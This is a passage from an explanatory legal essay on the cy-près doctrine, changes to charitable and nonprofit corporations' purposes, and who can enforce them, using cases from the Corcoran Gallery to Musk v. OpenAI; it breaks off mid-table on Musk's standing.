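The traditional standard is "as nearly as possible", which implies that one proposal is nearest and the court should find it. The first two Restatements required only a purpose within the donor's general charitable intention. The New York Community Trust's *Changing Donor-Imposed Restrictions* (2013) describes this as a move away from earlier attempts to replicate the donor's wishes.

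The third Restatement requires a substitute purpose that "reasonably approximates" the original. According to its commentary, the substitute need not be the closest one possible. If several proposals are reasonably close, the court should prefer the most useful, on the theory that charitable donors would usually want the same. A proposal that is far from the donor's purpose therefore does not qualify, however useful it is.

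The Uniform Trust Code has the loosest wording, requiring only a use "consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes". Lopez suggests that the doctrine now accepts a purpose that is merely near enough to the original, and warns that the code could even justify *Da Costa v. De Pas*, in which money for the study of Jewish law went to Christian instruction, since both uses are educational. That reading stretches the text, because a court would first have to describe the gift as one for education in general. But the code has no rule on how broadly judges may describe a purpose.

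In *Beyond Donor Intent*, Magallanes argues that the new wording has changed less than this suggests. Judges applying the code still hear evidence about the donor's probable wishes and look for the proposal that fits them best. Statutes also mix the standards. Under the D.C. Code, courts must follow the donor's "probable intention" when they relax certain restrictions on funds held by institutions. When the purpose itself has failed, the new use need only be consistent with the charitable purposes in the gift document.

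### Rival plans for the Corcoran Gallery

The 2014 Corcoran Gallery case illustrates how a court compares substitutes. William Corcoran, a banker, founded the gallery by a trust deed in 1869, and its trustees later added an art college with his support. Washington judge Robert Okun found that the museum could not viably continue, and asked whether the trustees' plan was "as near as possible" to Corcoran's purpose. The District's trust statute requires only that a plan be consistent with that purpose, but the trustees had stated the stricter test in their own motion, as ArtsJournal's *Do You Know the Way to Cy Pres* (2014) pointed out. They had to show that their plan more likely than not met this test (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard).

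The judge had four options. Brankov (2015), in *No More Strings Attached*, sets out the terms of the two main ones:

- **The trustees' plan.** The National Gallery of Art would keep the best works and try to place the others in the Washington area. George Washington University would take over the building, which needed at least $71 million of renovation, along with the college.
- **A partnership with the University of Maryland.** Maryland first proposed to spend $71 million on the building over ten years and to provide $24 million in cash and staff over four. It later cut this to $46 million over five years, as a loan secured on the building and the art, and asked to nominate most of the board.
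- **A fundraising campaign.** A local philanthropist, Wayne Reynolds, offered to lead a new board of donors.
- **No change.** The Corcoran would carry on under the existing deed.

Opponents of the merger, whose main concern was keeping the Corcoran independent, argued that the trustees were giving away $43 million as well as the building, whereas the Maryland plan would have brought cash into the trust (Art Law Report, 2014).

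Okun approved the trustees' plan. He described Corcoran's "primary intent" as creating a gallery and an art college in Washington that would encourage the production and preservation of fine art. Under the plan, the college would continue with a financially secure partner, the university would renovate the building, and the public could still visit a smaller gallery there. Maryland offered less money at more risk. If the trustees did nothing, the gallery would probably close and the college would probably lose its accreditation. Okun called the opponents' alternatives "amorphous and aspirational" (Diverse, *Judge Approves Merger of Corcoran Gallery of Art*). *Corcoran Merger Approved, Cy Prés Ruling Treats Deaccession as Non-Starter* (O'Donnell, 2014) adds that any of them would have required new negotiations, putting the coming academic year at risk.

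In a passage quoted in Washingtonian's *The Corcoran Will Be Dissolved, Judge Rules* (2014), the judge admitted that the plan had a serious flaw because it would end the Corcoran's independence, which the Maryland proposal would not have done. He thought William Corcoran would have disliked this, but would have been glad to see the college survive at a university whose board Corcoran had once chaired.

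The result depended largely on how Okun described the purpose. The deed called for the "perpetual establishment" of a public gallery, but his summary of the primary intent mentioned neither permanence nor independence. If it had, Maryland's plan would have looked closer to the original purpose. In the du Pont case, Chancellor Allen treated the family's land as part of the central aim, so he rejected a better-equipped department elsewhere.

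ArtsJournal complained that Okun had given too much credence to managers who wanted the merger. Brankov, however, reports that Okun refused to approve any plan merely because the trustees had made it in good faith, and that he did not consider himself bound by the attorney general's support. He also held that past mismanagement was no reason to refuse cy-près unless the trustees had deliberately harmed the institution. But he compared the options that were actually available, and by the time of the hearing the trustees had signed agreements only with the National Gallery and George Washington University. A board can therefore narrow a judge's choice long before the hearing by deciding whom to negotiate with.

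### Whose wishes should count

Most courts still try to work out what the donor would have wanted. The charity accepted the property on the donor's terms, and keeping to those terms reassures future donors and protects unusual causes that officials would never choose. Lopez cites Justice Powell of the US Supreme Court, who valued tax exemption because it encouraged "diverse, indeed often sharply conflicting, activities and viewpoints".

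But a donor who never imagined failure had no wishes about it. Ohio's highest court conceded in 1975 that judges can only guess what such a donor would have intended. Trying to work out the donor's wishes can also produce awkward results. Magallanes describes a church that had received a house in 1899 as a home for its pastor. The church wanted to sell the house, pay the pastor a housing allowance and put the proceeds in its general account. The court allowed the sale but made the church keep the money in a separate trust for the pastor's housing. In the Hawaiian Humane Society's case, a lower court rejected a plan that the society and the donor's heirs all supported. The appeal court approved it, relying heavily on evidence from the donor's daughter about what her mother would have wanted.

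Magallanes would replace this search with a "reasonable donor" test. Once a purpose had failed, the court would weigh the public benefit of the proposed change, the time and cultural change since the gift, the administrative burden of each alternative, and the risk of deterring future conditional gifts. The argument for the test is that the law has already protected the donor by requiring proof of failure, and a second inquiry into the donor's mind adds expense without adding much accuracy. But people often give to charity for personal reasons that a reasonable stranger would not share, and a judge may well attribute their own views to the reasonable donor. The test would also favour trustees, since they usually write the proposal.

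Gary gives more weight to the public, whose idea of a good use may differ from the donor's and the charity's. Since charities owe their legal privileges to the public benefit they bring, it seems reasonable to ask what the public would gain from each proposal. Deciding who should judge this is much harder, because neither the attorney general nor the courts have any special skill in ranking good causes. If they took the test literally, they would nearly always choose a proposal for a common disease over one for a rare disease, and donors could no longer count on their money supporting neglected work.

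Lopez wants the law to do the opposite and presume that donors had only a specific intent. His best argument is that most donors in these cases named a particular school or hospital and wrote nothing about a wider cause, so courts should take them at their word. Donors who did want cy-près would soon learn to ask for it in their wills. One donor in Washington state had already done this, instructing the court to apply "the French rule" if the trust could not continue as written.

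The obvious objection is that the heirs would receive a windfall. Lopez answers that a substitute charity receives one too, since the donor chose neither. He adds that tracing heirs is expensive but so is choosing a charity, and cites a 1965 Pennsylvania case in which nine institutions competed for one fund. These replies are fair, but they do not establish that heirs have the better claim. A donor who never considered that the purpose might fail did not plan to enrich distant relatives, but did choose to give the money to charity. Better drafting would also not help existing trusts whose donors have died.

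### A fund for a cured disease

Suppose a woman leaves $20 million in 1990 for research to cure Alder disease, an invented muscle disorder that killed her son. In 2026 scientists find a cure, and the trustees receive three proposals:

- **Treatment:** pay for the cure for 500 patients who cannot afford it.
- **Related research:** study a similar muscle disorder that affects 30,000 people.
- **Vaccination:** vaccinate children in poor countries, which would save the most lives.

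A court might rank them as follows.

| Standard | Likely ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As nearly as possible | Treatment, related research, vaccination | Treatment helps people with the disease she named |
| Reasonable approximation | Related research, treatment, vaccination | The first two are both close, and related research could help more people; vaccination is too remote |
| Consistency with the donor's charitable purposes | Treatment and related research tied, then vaccination | Vaccination qualifies only if the court reads her purpose as health in general |
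| Reasonable donor | Related research, treatment, vaccination | Related research helps more people than treatment and is less likely than vaccination to deter donors |
| Public benefit | Vaccination, related research, treatment | Vaccination saves the most lives |
| Presumed specific intent | None, unless the trustees prove a wider intent | The money goes back to her estate |

The first ranking is debatable. She paid for research and never for medicine, so a lawyer for the related-research proposal could argue that it is closer to her plan. If her will explained that she wanted to spare other families what hers had suffered from Alder disease, the case for treatment would be stronger.

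If the trust had a clause leaving the money to her nephews once a cure existed, the clause would take effect thirty-six years after the trust began. That is too late under the uniform version of section 413(b), but the nephews would receive the money in Maine, where the limit is fifty years, and in Delaware and the District of Columbia, which set no limit.

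## How far the rule binds nonprofit corporations

Most cy-près law developed around trusts, but most American charities, including those in AI safety, are corporations. Eason, in *Motive, Duty, and the Management of Restricted Charitable Gifts*, cites an estimate that, excluding churches and private foundations, about 78% of charities are corporations and 2% are charitable trusts.

A charity's legal form affects who can change its mission. Trustees must ask a court to change a trust's purpose, unless the trust document lets them choose a new one. A nonprofit corporation's directors can usually vote to amend the purposes in its articles of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. Brody (2004) explains in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* that some states also require directors to notify the attorney general or go to court before they change the purposes.

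When a nonprofit corporation amends its purpose, the amendment mainly governs future money, and assets the corporation already holds may stay bound to the old purpose. Suppose an institute has raised $10 million for AI safety research, and its directors amend its purpose to teaching computing in schools. They can spend next year's donations on lessons. Whether they can also spend the $10 million that way depends largely on state law and on what the institute told its donors.

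### Two medical charities in California

California has some of the strictest case law. Its courts start from the principle, found in a 1953 property tax case, that a purely charitable corporation holds all its assets in trust for the purposes in its articles, even if donors attached no conditions to their gifts.

The Supreme Court of California considered a change of mission in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). The college had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopaths held the same licences as other doctors, but their training emphasised muscles, bones and treatment by hand more. In 1961 the board decided to drop "osteopathic" from the college's name and seek approval as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23, alleging that the college held more than $1.5 million in trust and had raised donations by presenting itself as a school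 of osteopathy.

California's attorney general had reviewed the plan and declined to stop it on the ground that it would not harm the public interest. Justice Traynor called that test "clearly incorrect". He wrote that a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, so a benefit to the public is not enough. The majority trustees pointed out that the articles allowed the college to teach "all branches of learning" related to health. Traynor answered that, if the allegations were true, conventional medicine belonged in the curriculum only as far as it helped train osteopaths.

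Despite this broad language, the court decided only that the three trustees could sue and that their allegations, if true, described a breach of trust. It did not decide whether the new teaching would really differ from the old. The college became a conventional medical school and later joined the University of California.

The California Court of Appeal went further in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), because the facts were not in dispute. A Catholic corporation had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 its board agreed to lease the hospital to an outside operator for 25 years, for at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. It planned to spend much of the rent on clinics that would treat poor people for free.

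The attorney general objected that this would abandon the corporation's main purpose, and the court agreed. The articles listed several purposes, including "acts of Christian charity", but nearly all presupposed a hospital, and none mentioned clinics. The corporation had also run a hospital for 44 years, told the tax authorities that this was its business, and raised money for it. The judges were willing to assume that the clinics were a worthy use of the money, but held that the corporation was "bound by its articles of incorporation". It could either keep its assets and run a hospital, or give up the hospital and pass the assets to the successors named in the articles.

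The court did not mention cy-près. The board had not amended the corporation's purposes to cover the clinics, and it had not tried to prove that running a hospital was impracticable, although the hospital was in financial difficulty. Brody describes the ruling as strict cy-près. In one respect it was stricter than that, because the court never asked whether clinics were a close enough substitute for a hospital.

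The wording of the articles can matter a great deal. Brody cites, by contrast, a 1961 Illinois case about a Methodist corporation whose purpose was to operate "hospitals". The state's highest court held that the corporation could give up its Carbondale site without cy-près, since another nonprofit would keep running the hospital. Likewise, a corporation formed to reduce the risks of advanced AI could probably move from studying the inner workings of models to studying regulation without amending its articles. A corporation formed to operate an AI testing laboratory might have to keep the laboratory open even if its directors thought policy research more useful. Under the reasoning in *Queen of Angels*, its name, tax filings and fundraising appeals could count against it.

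### What an amendment can do

Unlike the two California boards, the Knapp Foundation in New York had amended its purposes to cover the disputed activity, which led to the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Alco Gravure v. Knapp* (1985). Joseph Knapp had set up the foundation in 1923 to help employees of his printing and publishing companies and their families, usually with loans. By the 1980s almost nobody applied, and the trustees had received only one request since 1978. The foundation also had to pay federal income tax because it existed mainly for employees.

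In January 1983 the trustees amended the charter to let them give the foundation's money to any other charity Knapp had founded. They had in mind a North Carolina charity that they also ran, which made no grants to individuals. The attorney general did not object, and a judge approved the amendment. The trustees then transferred $700,000, most of the fund. Two employees and a company that claimed to be a successor to one of Knapp's companies sued.

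The court held that the judge's approval was not enough. New York's nonprofit law allowed boards to amend their charters, but it also required them to spend gifts as the donor had directed until a court released the restriction. A nonprofit that dissolved had to give its assets to organisations doing "substantially similar" work. Trustees could not avoid these rules by rewriting the charter first. A judge had to apply what the court called a "quasi-cy pres" review to decide whether the money could properly be used for a different purpose.

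Judge Jasen dissented, arguing that the majority's theory undermined a statute that gave charities wide freedom to govern themselves. The ruling is limited because it rests on the wording of New York's statute and concerned a fund with one founder and a narrow purpose. It also left open whether a judge should approve the transfer after a proper review. A year later, the same court gave directors more deference in a case about a multiple sclerosis charity, which Brody discusses. It held that judges reviewing a dissolution should give weight to the board's plan for the assets and not simply substitute their own.

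The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986) distinguished more clearly between assets a charity held before changing its purposes and those it received afterwards. The corporation was founded in 1892 to run a hospital based on homeopathy, which treats illness with very small doses of medicine. It had no building until 1940, when a trust created by Mary Ida Converse paid for one. In 1984 the board agreed to sell the hospital to a for-profit company. The following year it added new purposes, including convalescent homes and "any activity that promotes the health of the general public", so that the corporation could survive as a grant-maker.

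The state's attorney general argued that any new purpose had to further the corporation's dominant charitable purpose. The court found no such limit in the statute on amendments, and advised him to ask the legislature for one. It said that without the amendment, a corporation that gave up its only activity would be an "empty shell" and would have to dissolve.

The court ruled that proceeds from the Converse trust, and from unrestricted donations made before the amendment of 18 September 1985, could go to hospitals and convalescent homes on the terms of the Converse trust, but not to public health in general. Donations made after that date could go to any of the new purposes.

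The judges' formal reason was narrow and rested on a promise in the hospital's bylaws never to amend them in a way that conflicted with the Converse trust. The judges thought this a promise to every donor, and they stressed the "unique, intertwined relationship" between the hospital and the trust. More generally, they said that if a charity's board could move its funds to any purpose by amending the articles, it could act as its own cy-près court, and donors could not be sure that their money would go to similar causes. They quoted the attorney general's remark that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to take up research on live animals.

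Brody reads the case as support for a general rule about unrestricted gifts and reports that a later statute adopted the result. Massachusetts now also requires most charities to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before they sell substantially all their property and materially change their activities. The notice period is 90 days for nonprofit acute-care hospitals selling a substantial part of their assets or operations to buyers other than public charities.

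### Delaware's corporate approach

Delaware law is less certain on this question, which matters here because the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation. In the main case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's attorney general challenged the people who controlled the Kirby family's foundation over who was entitled to run it and over a transaction in which its managers had a personal interest.

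The Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors under corporate law rather than the stricter rules for trustees, because the founder had chosen to create a corporation. It said courts should not second-guess charity directors' valid decisions any more than those of business directors. But a charity has a limited purpose, so the court held that those in control have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". It would allow a challenge to an action that posed an immediate threat of subverting the foundation's purpose.

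Nobody in *Oberly* had tried to change the foundation's mission, so the case does not establish how an amendment affects assets a corporation already holds. Directors who wanted to redirect old donations would rely on the passage about deference, and their opponents would rely on the special duty. The choice between trust law and corporate law matters unusually much in Delaware because section 3541 of its trust law sets a narrow test. Redirecting a nonprofit corporation's general funds would be very difficult if a court treated them as trust property under that section, but a board vote might be enough if the court applied only corporate law.

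The two states' corporation statutes differ in a similar way.

| Step | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the purposes | The board and any voting members can amend, but this does not by itself free property from a trust | A majority of the governing body can amend, unless the founding document also gives members a vote |
| Sell substantially all assets | The board and any voting members must approve, and the corporation must normally give the attorney general 20 days' written notice | The board and any voting members must approve |
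| Dissolve | The assets go where the articles and any trust direct, under a court order unless the attorney general waives objections | The board and any voting members must approve |

California's statute also lets the attorney general tell a board in advance whether the state would oppose an amendment. Delaware's general corporation law has no equivalent procedure and does not normally require the attorney general's approval for any of these steps. Delaware's attorney general can still sue under the common law to protect charitable assets, which gives the office some leverage over a board that wants a quick and certain deal.

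### Which assets stay bound

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, distinguishes general gifts from restricted ones in its third Restatement of Trusts. According to Brody, a donation to a hospital or university for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a donation for research on a particular disease does. The institute later produced the Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations, which covers charitable corporations as well as trusts. Eason describes a 2009 draft of it as much more oriented towards corporate governance than earlier reforms. The draft still required charities to follow legal procedures before departing from the terms of a restricted gift. On this approach, a general donation leaves directors more discretion than a restricted one.

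Brody, who worked on an early version of the project, describes a more liberal rule for the corporation's other assets. A board that amended the corporation's purposes could spend earned income, and perhaps old unrestricted gifts, on the new mission, and would need a release only for restricted gifts.

Suppose the institute's $10 million in the earlier example consists of $3 million in grants for named projects, $5 million in general donations and $2 million earned by testing AI models for companies. Under the liberal rule, the directors could spend $7 million on computing lessons. Under the general reading of *Hahnemann*, they could spend at most the $2 million in fees, because the other $8 million came from donors before the amendment. In California they might have to keep all $10 million for AI safety, because the 1953 principle covers everything a charitable corporation owns.

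Some money that a charity receives after amending its purpose may still be tied to the old one. In the New York case *Matter of Hummel*, two trusts left money to Child's Hospital in Albany. The hospital had stopped treating patients in 1999 and amended its certificate to become a charity supporting the local Episcopal diocese. A trial judge used cy-près to send the bequests to one of the organisations that had bought the hospital's assets, and the converted charity appealed. A donor who names a hospital in a will may not have meant to support whatever the corporation later became.

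### The looser federal tax rule

Nearly all AI safety nonprofits in the United States also depend on federal tax exemption, which has its own rule about leftover assets. A charity exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code must dedicate its assets to exempt purposes. When it dissolves, the assets must go to one or more of those purposes or to a government for a public purpose, or a court may distribute them in the way it thinks will best serve the organisation's general aims. Most charities meet this requirement with a clause in their articles.

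The tax rule is looser than cy-près because any exempt purpose will do. An AI safety institute could satisfy it by giving its remaining money to an opera company or an animal shelter. The rule exists mainly to stop insiders from taking the assets, and it does not protect the original cause. State law has to do that. (State law also polices insiders. In the Supreme Court of California's *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), the attorney general had sued over land that a dissolving nonprofit had given to its own members.)

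Sales of nonprofit hospitals to for-profit companies show how wide this gap can be. Brody reports that 27 states had passed laws on such conversions by 2000, after some early sales to insiders at favourable prices. The laws typically require the proceeds to go to health care in the community the hospital served. One foundation created by a conversion where no such law applied decided that public programmes already met the needs of most uninsured patients, and turned to education instead.

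The founders of an AI safety nonprofit could write its articles to direct any remaining assets to another organisation working to reduce the risks of advanced AI, with the standard tax wording as a fallback. This would give a court a more specific instruction to enforce than the tax wording alone.

### The March of Dimes

The March of Dimes is the best-known American charity to outlive its purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It paid for patients' care and for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would turn to birth defects and other conditions, and it eventually took the name of its annual fundraising campaign. Its leaders chose the new mission, whereas a master in chancery had chosen the new use for Francis Jackson's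 anti-slavery fund.

The foundation's donors sometimes caused it legal trouble. Brody cites a 1961 federal appeal court case from Catawba County, North Carolina, about whether campaign publicity had tied donations to a specific use. The court held that the publicity did not stop the foundation from changing its plans to make its work more effective, at least while polio victims in the county received adequate care. The court did not rule on the move to birth defects, and its condition about local patients suggests that it might have objected if the foundation had abandoned them.

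The change probably went smoothly in part because the foundation relied on yearly appeals. It could tell donors about the new mission and let them decide whether to keep giving. A charity funded by a large endowment does not need its donors to keep giving, so its old donors depend more on the law. An AI safety nonprofit could be in either position, depending on whether it raises grants each year or holds one very large gift.

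### Should directors control the mission?

Robert Katz argues in *Let Charitable Directors Direct* (2005), which Eason cites, that trust law should not limit a board's discretion over a charitable corporation's mission or its unrestricted assets.

Brody gives several reasons for a rule of this kind. Donors who want to bind a charity can restrict their gifts, and those who give without conditions should expect it to adapt. It is also reasonable to assume that a charity spends its unrestricted gifts first, so earlier donors' money has already gone to the purpose they knew. Founders who want a more permanent mission can choose a trust. Brody also worries that directors who fear liability under cy-près for changing course may decide it is legally safer to carry on while the organisation deteriorates.

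The assumption about spending is the weakest of these points, since it does not fit a charity with a large endowment. The argument from consent also depends on donors knowing more about the law than most of them do. Few donors read a charity's articles or check how easily the board can amend them. They rely on its appeals, which is why the judges in *Hahnemann* found the example of the animal home persuasive. Someone who gave to a group that wanted to slow down AI development would be just as surprised if a new board decided to speed it up.

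Eason's article on restricted gifts offers another reason to limit boards' freedom. One of the four motives he identifies for attaching conditions to a gift is to stop managers from straying from the donor's own view of the cause. If many donors distrust managers in this way, a rule that gives boards more freedom could discourage donations. Katz's side can fairly reply that these donors have already protected themselves by restricting their gifts. Eason's point therefore supports firm enforcement of restrictions more than it supports trust rules for general funds. He also criticises cy-près as it stands, because he thinks its unpredictable results tempt managers to change the use of a gift without asking anyone.

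Enforcing a restriction can also be very expensive. One family's dispute with Princeton University over a restricted gift lasted five and a half years and cost the two sides $80 million before they settled (Goodwin, *Ask Not What Your Charity Can Do for You*).

Others would hold directors to a "duty of obedience" to the charity's original mission. Daniel Kurtz, a former New York charity regulator, is one of its main supporters. A New York trial court accepted the duty in 1999, when it upheld the attorney general's objection to the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital's sale of its assets. The judge wrote that leaving a charity's central mission should be an "option of last resort", because a board in financial trouble might otherwise find it easier to sell the assets and choose new priorities than to save the old ones. Brody suggests almost the opposite duty, to keep the charity's purpose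 current and useful.

She also offers a compromise in which directors could move freely within the same field, but a substantial change of purpose would need public oversight or a stricter review. This seems the most workable of the proposals, since it would spare a research institute from going to court whenever its methods changed and still protect donors from a complete reversal. Its weakness is that, as with the choice of substitute purposes, the result depends on how broadly someone describes the field. Making AI models more reliable and campaigning against their development could both count as AI safety, yet many people who pay for one would refuse to pay for the other.

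### The steps a board must take

If a nonprofit corporation raised money to test AI models for dangerous abilities and now wants to train safety researchers instead, its directors have to work through the following steps.

1. **Read the articles.** If the purpose is to reduce the risks of AI, training probably fits and the board can simply vote for it. If the purpose is to test models, the board needs an amendment. It should also check what it has told donors and the tax authorities.
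2. **Sort the money.** The accounts should separate restricted grants, general donations and earned income, with the date of each gift. Restricted grants need the donor's consent or another lawful release, whatever the articles say.
3. **Amend the purposes.** The directors, and any members with a vote, approve the new wording. They must keep it within the purposes that tax law allows and report the change to the federal tax authorities. Some states also require notice to the attorney general or a judge's approval.
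4. **Keep the old money apart.** Until they have clear authority to do otherwise, the directors should spend earlier donations on testing and use only new money for training. In California they can ask the attorney general whether the state would object to a wider use. In Delaware they would need legal advice on how far *Oberly* protects them.
5. **Apply for cy-près if the old purpose has failed.** If nobody needs the tests any more, the board can ask a court to release the remaining funds for training, under the state's rules on failure and on substitute purposes.
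6. **Follow the rules on sale or dissolution if the organisation is closing.** A California corporation that sells its laboratory and nearly everything else must normally notify the attorney general first. If it dissolves, it must pay its debts, return any gift that the donor made on condition of return, and pass on the rest under its articles and any trust. A recipient that satisfies the tax rule may still be too far from the original purpose for state law.

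## Who can ask for a change, object to it or enforce it

An American judge can release old donations from their original restrictions, or stop a board from misusing them, only after one of the few people with a legal right to be heard brings the matter to court.

### From petition to order

A cy-près case usually starts with a petition from whoever holds the property, either the trustees of a trust or the charity that received a restricted gift. The attorney general can also apply, and the Uniform Trust Code lets the donor of a charitable trust do so too. The petition describes the original gift, explains why its purpose has failed and proposes a new one. Leaving out the new purpose is risky, as the Medical Center of Delaware found when it asked for the du Pont building fund without naming a use for it.

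The petitioner must then notify everyone whose rights the order could affect. This always includes the attorney general and the people who would take the property if the gift ended, such as the donor's heirs or the recipient named in a gift over. But the standard text of the model law on institutional funds lets a charity change a restriction without going to court if the fund is worth less than $25,000 and is more than twenty years old, and the charity gives the attorney general sixty days' notice.

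The attorney general's staff read the petition, ask for accounts and often negotiate changes before the hearing. The office then supports the petition, opposes it or takes no position. Delaware's attorney general opposed the du Pont petition, while the District of Columbia's supported the Corcoran trustees. The judge does not have to follow the office's position. In the Knapp case, New York's highest court overturned a transfer that the attorney general had not objected to.

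If nobody objects, the judge may decide from the written filings alone. A contested case needs witnesses, and evidence can range from architects' estimates to a daughter's memory of her mother's wishes. In the final order, the judge states the new purpose and sometimes appoints someone to monitor how it is carried out. The petitioner, the attorney general and anyone else the judge admitted as a party can appeal. Anyone the judge refused to admit can usually appeal only that refusal.

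In England, the Charity Commission, the government regulator, can approve a charity's new purpose without a court. Anyone who wants to sue a charity over how it is run normally needs the commission's permission first.

### When nobody files

If nobody files a cy-près petition, the property stays bound to its old purpose, however hopeless that purpose has become. Trustees might leave the money unspent or quietly spend it on something else. Spending it on something else is a breach of trust, but nothing happens until someone sues. A cy-près petitioner asks the court for permission to make a change, whereas the plaintiff in an enforcement suit asks it to stop or undo a change that the charity has made without permission.

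Attorneys general learn about unauthorised changes from complaints, newspapers and the charities' own filings, which can arrive late. In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and most of its technology from the nonprofit into a new company. A coalition of California charities and labour leaders argued in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that state law required OpenAI to report this transfer to the attorney general. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that it had, and cited an annual registration form dated 30 November 2020, more than twenty months after OpenAI announced the new company.

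Most state offices have few people to follow up. A national survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School, *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff working on charities in all the state offices that replied, at a time when the country had well over a million registered nonprofits. Nearly a third of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post. The count is ten years old, but it gives an idea of the scale. A small research institute that drifted from its purpose could easily escape notice, whereas both states concerned with OpenAI gave it a great deal of attention.

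### Why the public cannot sue

An ordinary member of the public cannot take a charity to court, even though charities exist to benefit the public. If anyone could sue, a charity might spend its donations defending itself against people who merely disliked its choices, and settling with one of them would not prevent others from suing. The problem would be worse for an AI organisation such as OpenAI, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, because every person alive could claim to be a beneficiary.

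The law makes exceptions for a few groups who have a closer connection to the charity.

**Directors.** The Supreme Court of California let the three trustees in *Holt* sue. Justice Traynor reasoned that suits by trustees carry little risk of harassment because trustees are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. California's statutes now give this right to directors and officers, and to members acting in the corporation's name. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the same court held that a director who has already sued can continue the suit after losing her seat. A director who resigns in protest before suing has probably given up the right.

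**Donors.** Traditionally, donors had no further say in a gift once they had made it. The second Restatement of Trusts expressly listed donors and their heirs among those who could not sue. The third Restatement reversed this for donors, and the Uniform Trust Code also lets them sue. California's courts had moved in the same direction by 2005, when one let a foundation sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. The foundation said the university had never appointed a qualified surgeon. A donor knows what the gift was for and may care more about it than any official does. But a donor can also be a competitor with a grudge, or may have died and so be unable to sue.

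**People with a special interest.** A court may hear from a small, well-defined group with more at stake than the general public. The employees in the Knapp case qualified because the foundation existed to help them. In the Corcoran case, the judge admitted some current students and staff as parties but not the campaign group that wanted to save the gallery. A researcher halfway through a fellowship might qualify if an AI safety institute abandoned its programme. Someone who feared harm from advanced AI would not, because any member of the public could claim the same interest.

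A **relator** is a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue on the public's behalf. The relator normally pays for the case, and the attorney general keeps control of it. This lets an understaffed attorney general's office pursue a case using the relator's lawyers, but only if it approves of the relator and the claim.

### One charity, two states

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. As Piedmont Exedra reported, both states give their attorneys general jurisdiction over its charitable assets. Their roles differ. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state of incorporation governs how a corporation runs itself, including its bylaws and board meetings, unless another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction.

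The coalition relied on that exception in April 2025, when it asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI. One of its members was the San Francisco Foundation, which had lost the Buck Trust case four decades earlier. The coalition accepted that Delaware law governed OpenAI's meetings and bylaws, but argued that California had the closer connection to the charitable assets because OpenAI had always been headquartered there and had raised and used its money there. It also pointed to California's statute on supervising charities, which covers out-of-state corporations that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. OpenAI had been on the state's register of charities since 2017.

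OpenAI replied to Bonta on 15 May 2025. Its reference to the "purported inapplicability" of the internal affairs doctrine suggests that it thought the doctrine did apply, but it chose not to argue the point. It wrote that questions about Bonta's authority and the choice between California and Delaware law were "not profitably addressed" while it was cooperating with both states. It disputed the facts instead, saying that it was not converting the nonprofit into a business, because the nonprofit would keep control, and that the nonprofit had received fair value for everything it transferred in 2019.

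In its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI argued that a California statute on who may enforce a charitable trust could not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. A federal judge rejected this in a footnote in January 2026, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, worked mainly there and had allegedly broken its duties there. The coalition had given much the same reasons. The ruling gives California's attorney general some help, but it concerned a private plaintiff's right to sue, and a federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind California's courts.

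It also leaves open whether California's trust principle or Delaware's more deferential corporate approach would govern a change of purpose. Neither attorney general can waive the other's powers, so in practice OpenAI needed both to accept its plans.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million. Most of this came in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million covered the rent on its offices until September 2020. He left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and over the next four years Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion. Musk started a rival company, xAI, in March 2023. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024 and later added Microsoft.

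Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI answered that his gifts came without conditions. The claim depended on whether the gifts were restricted, because a general donation creates no trust.

No gift agreement existed, so both sides relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman had proposed a nonprofit that would own the technology "for the good of the world", and Musk had replied "Agree on all". In September 2017, during an argument about raising money from investors, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed themselves to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote in his private notes, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"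 ("b-corp" meant a for-profit company with a social mission). But Musk had also suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI also pointed out that he had given most of the money before he received these assurances.

#### The 2025 ruling on an injunction

Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from taking any steps to become a for-profit while the case continued. She refused on 4 March 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). An injunction before trial requires strong evidence that the plaintiff will win, and she called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up". But she also wrote that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit would cause serious and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial on the trust claim alone.

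She ruled several times, under different rules, on whether Musk had the right to sue. Her rulings and the attorney general's decision on his request to act as a relator show how each route works.

| Route | Result for Musk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Member, director or officer | Failed, March 2025 | He had left OpenAI, and past membership was not enough |
| Relator | Refused, April 2025 | The attorney general declined to authorise him |
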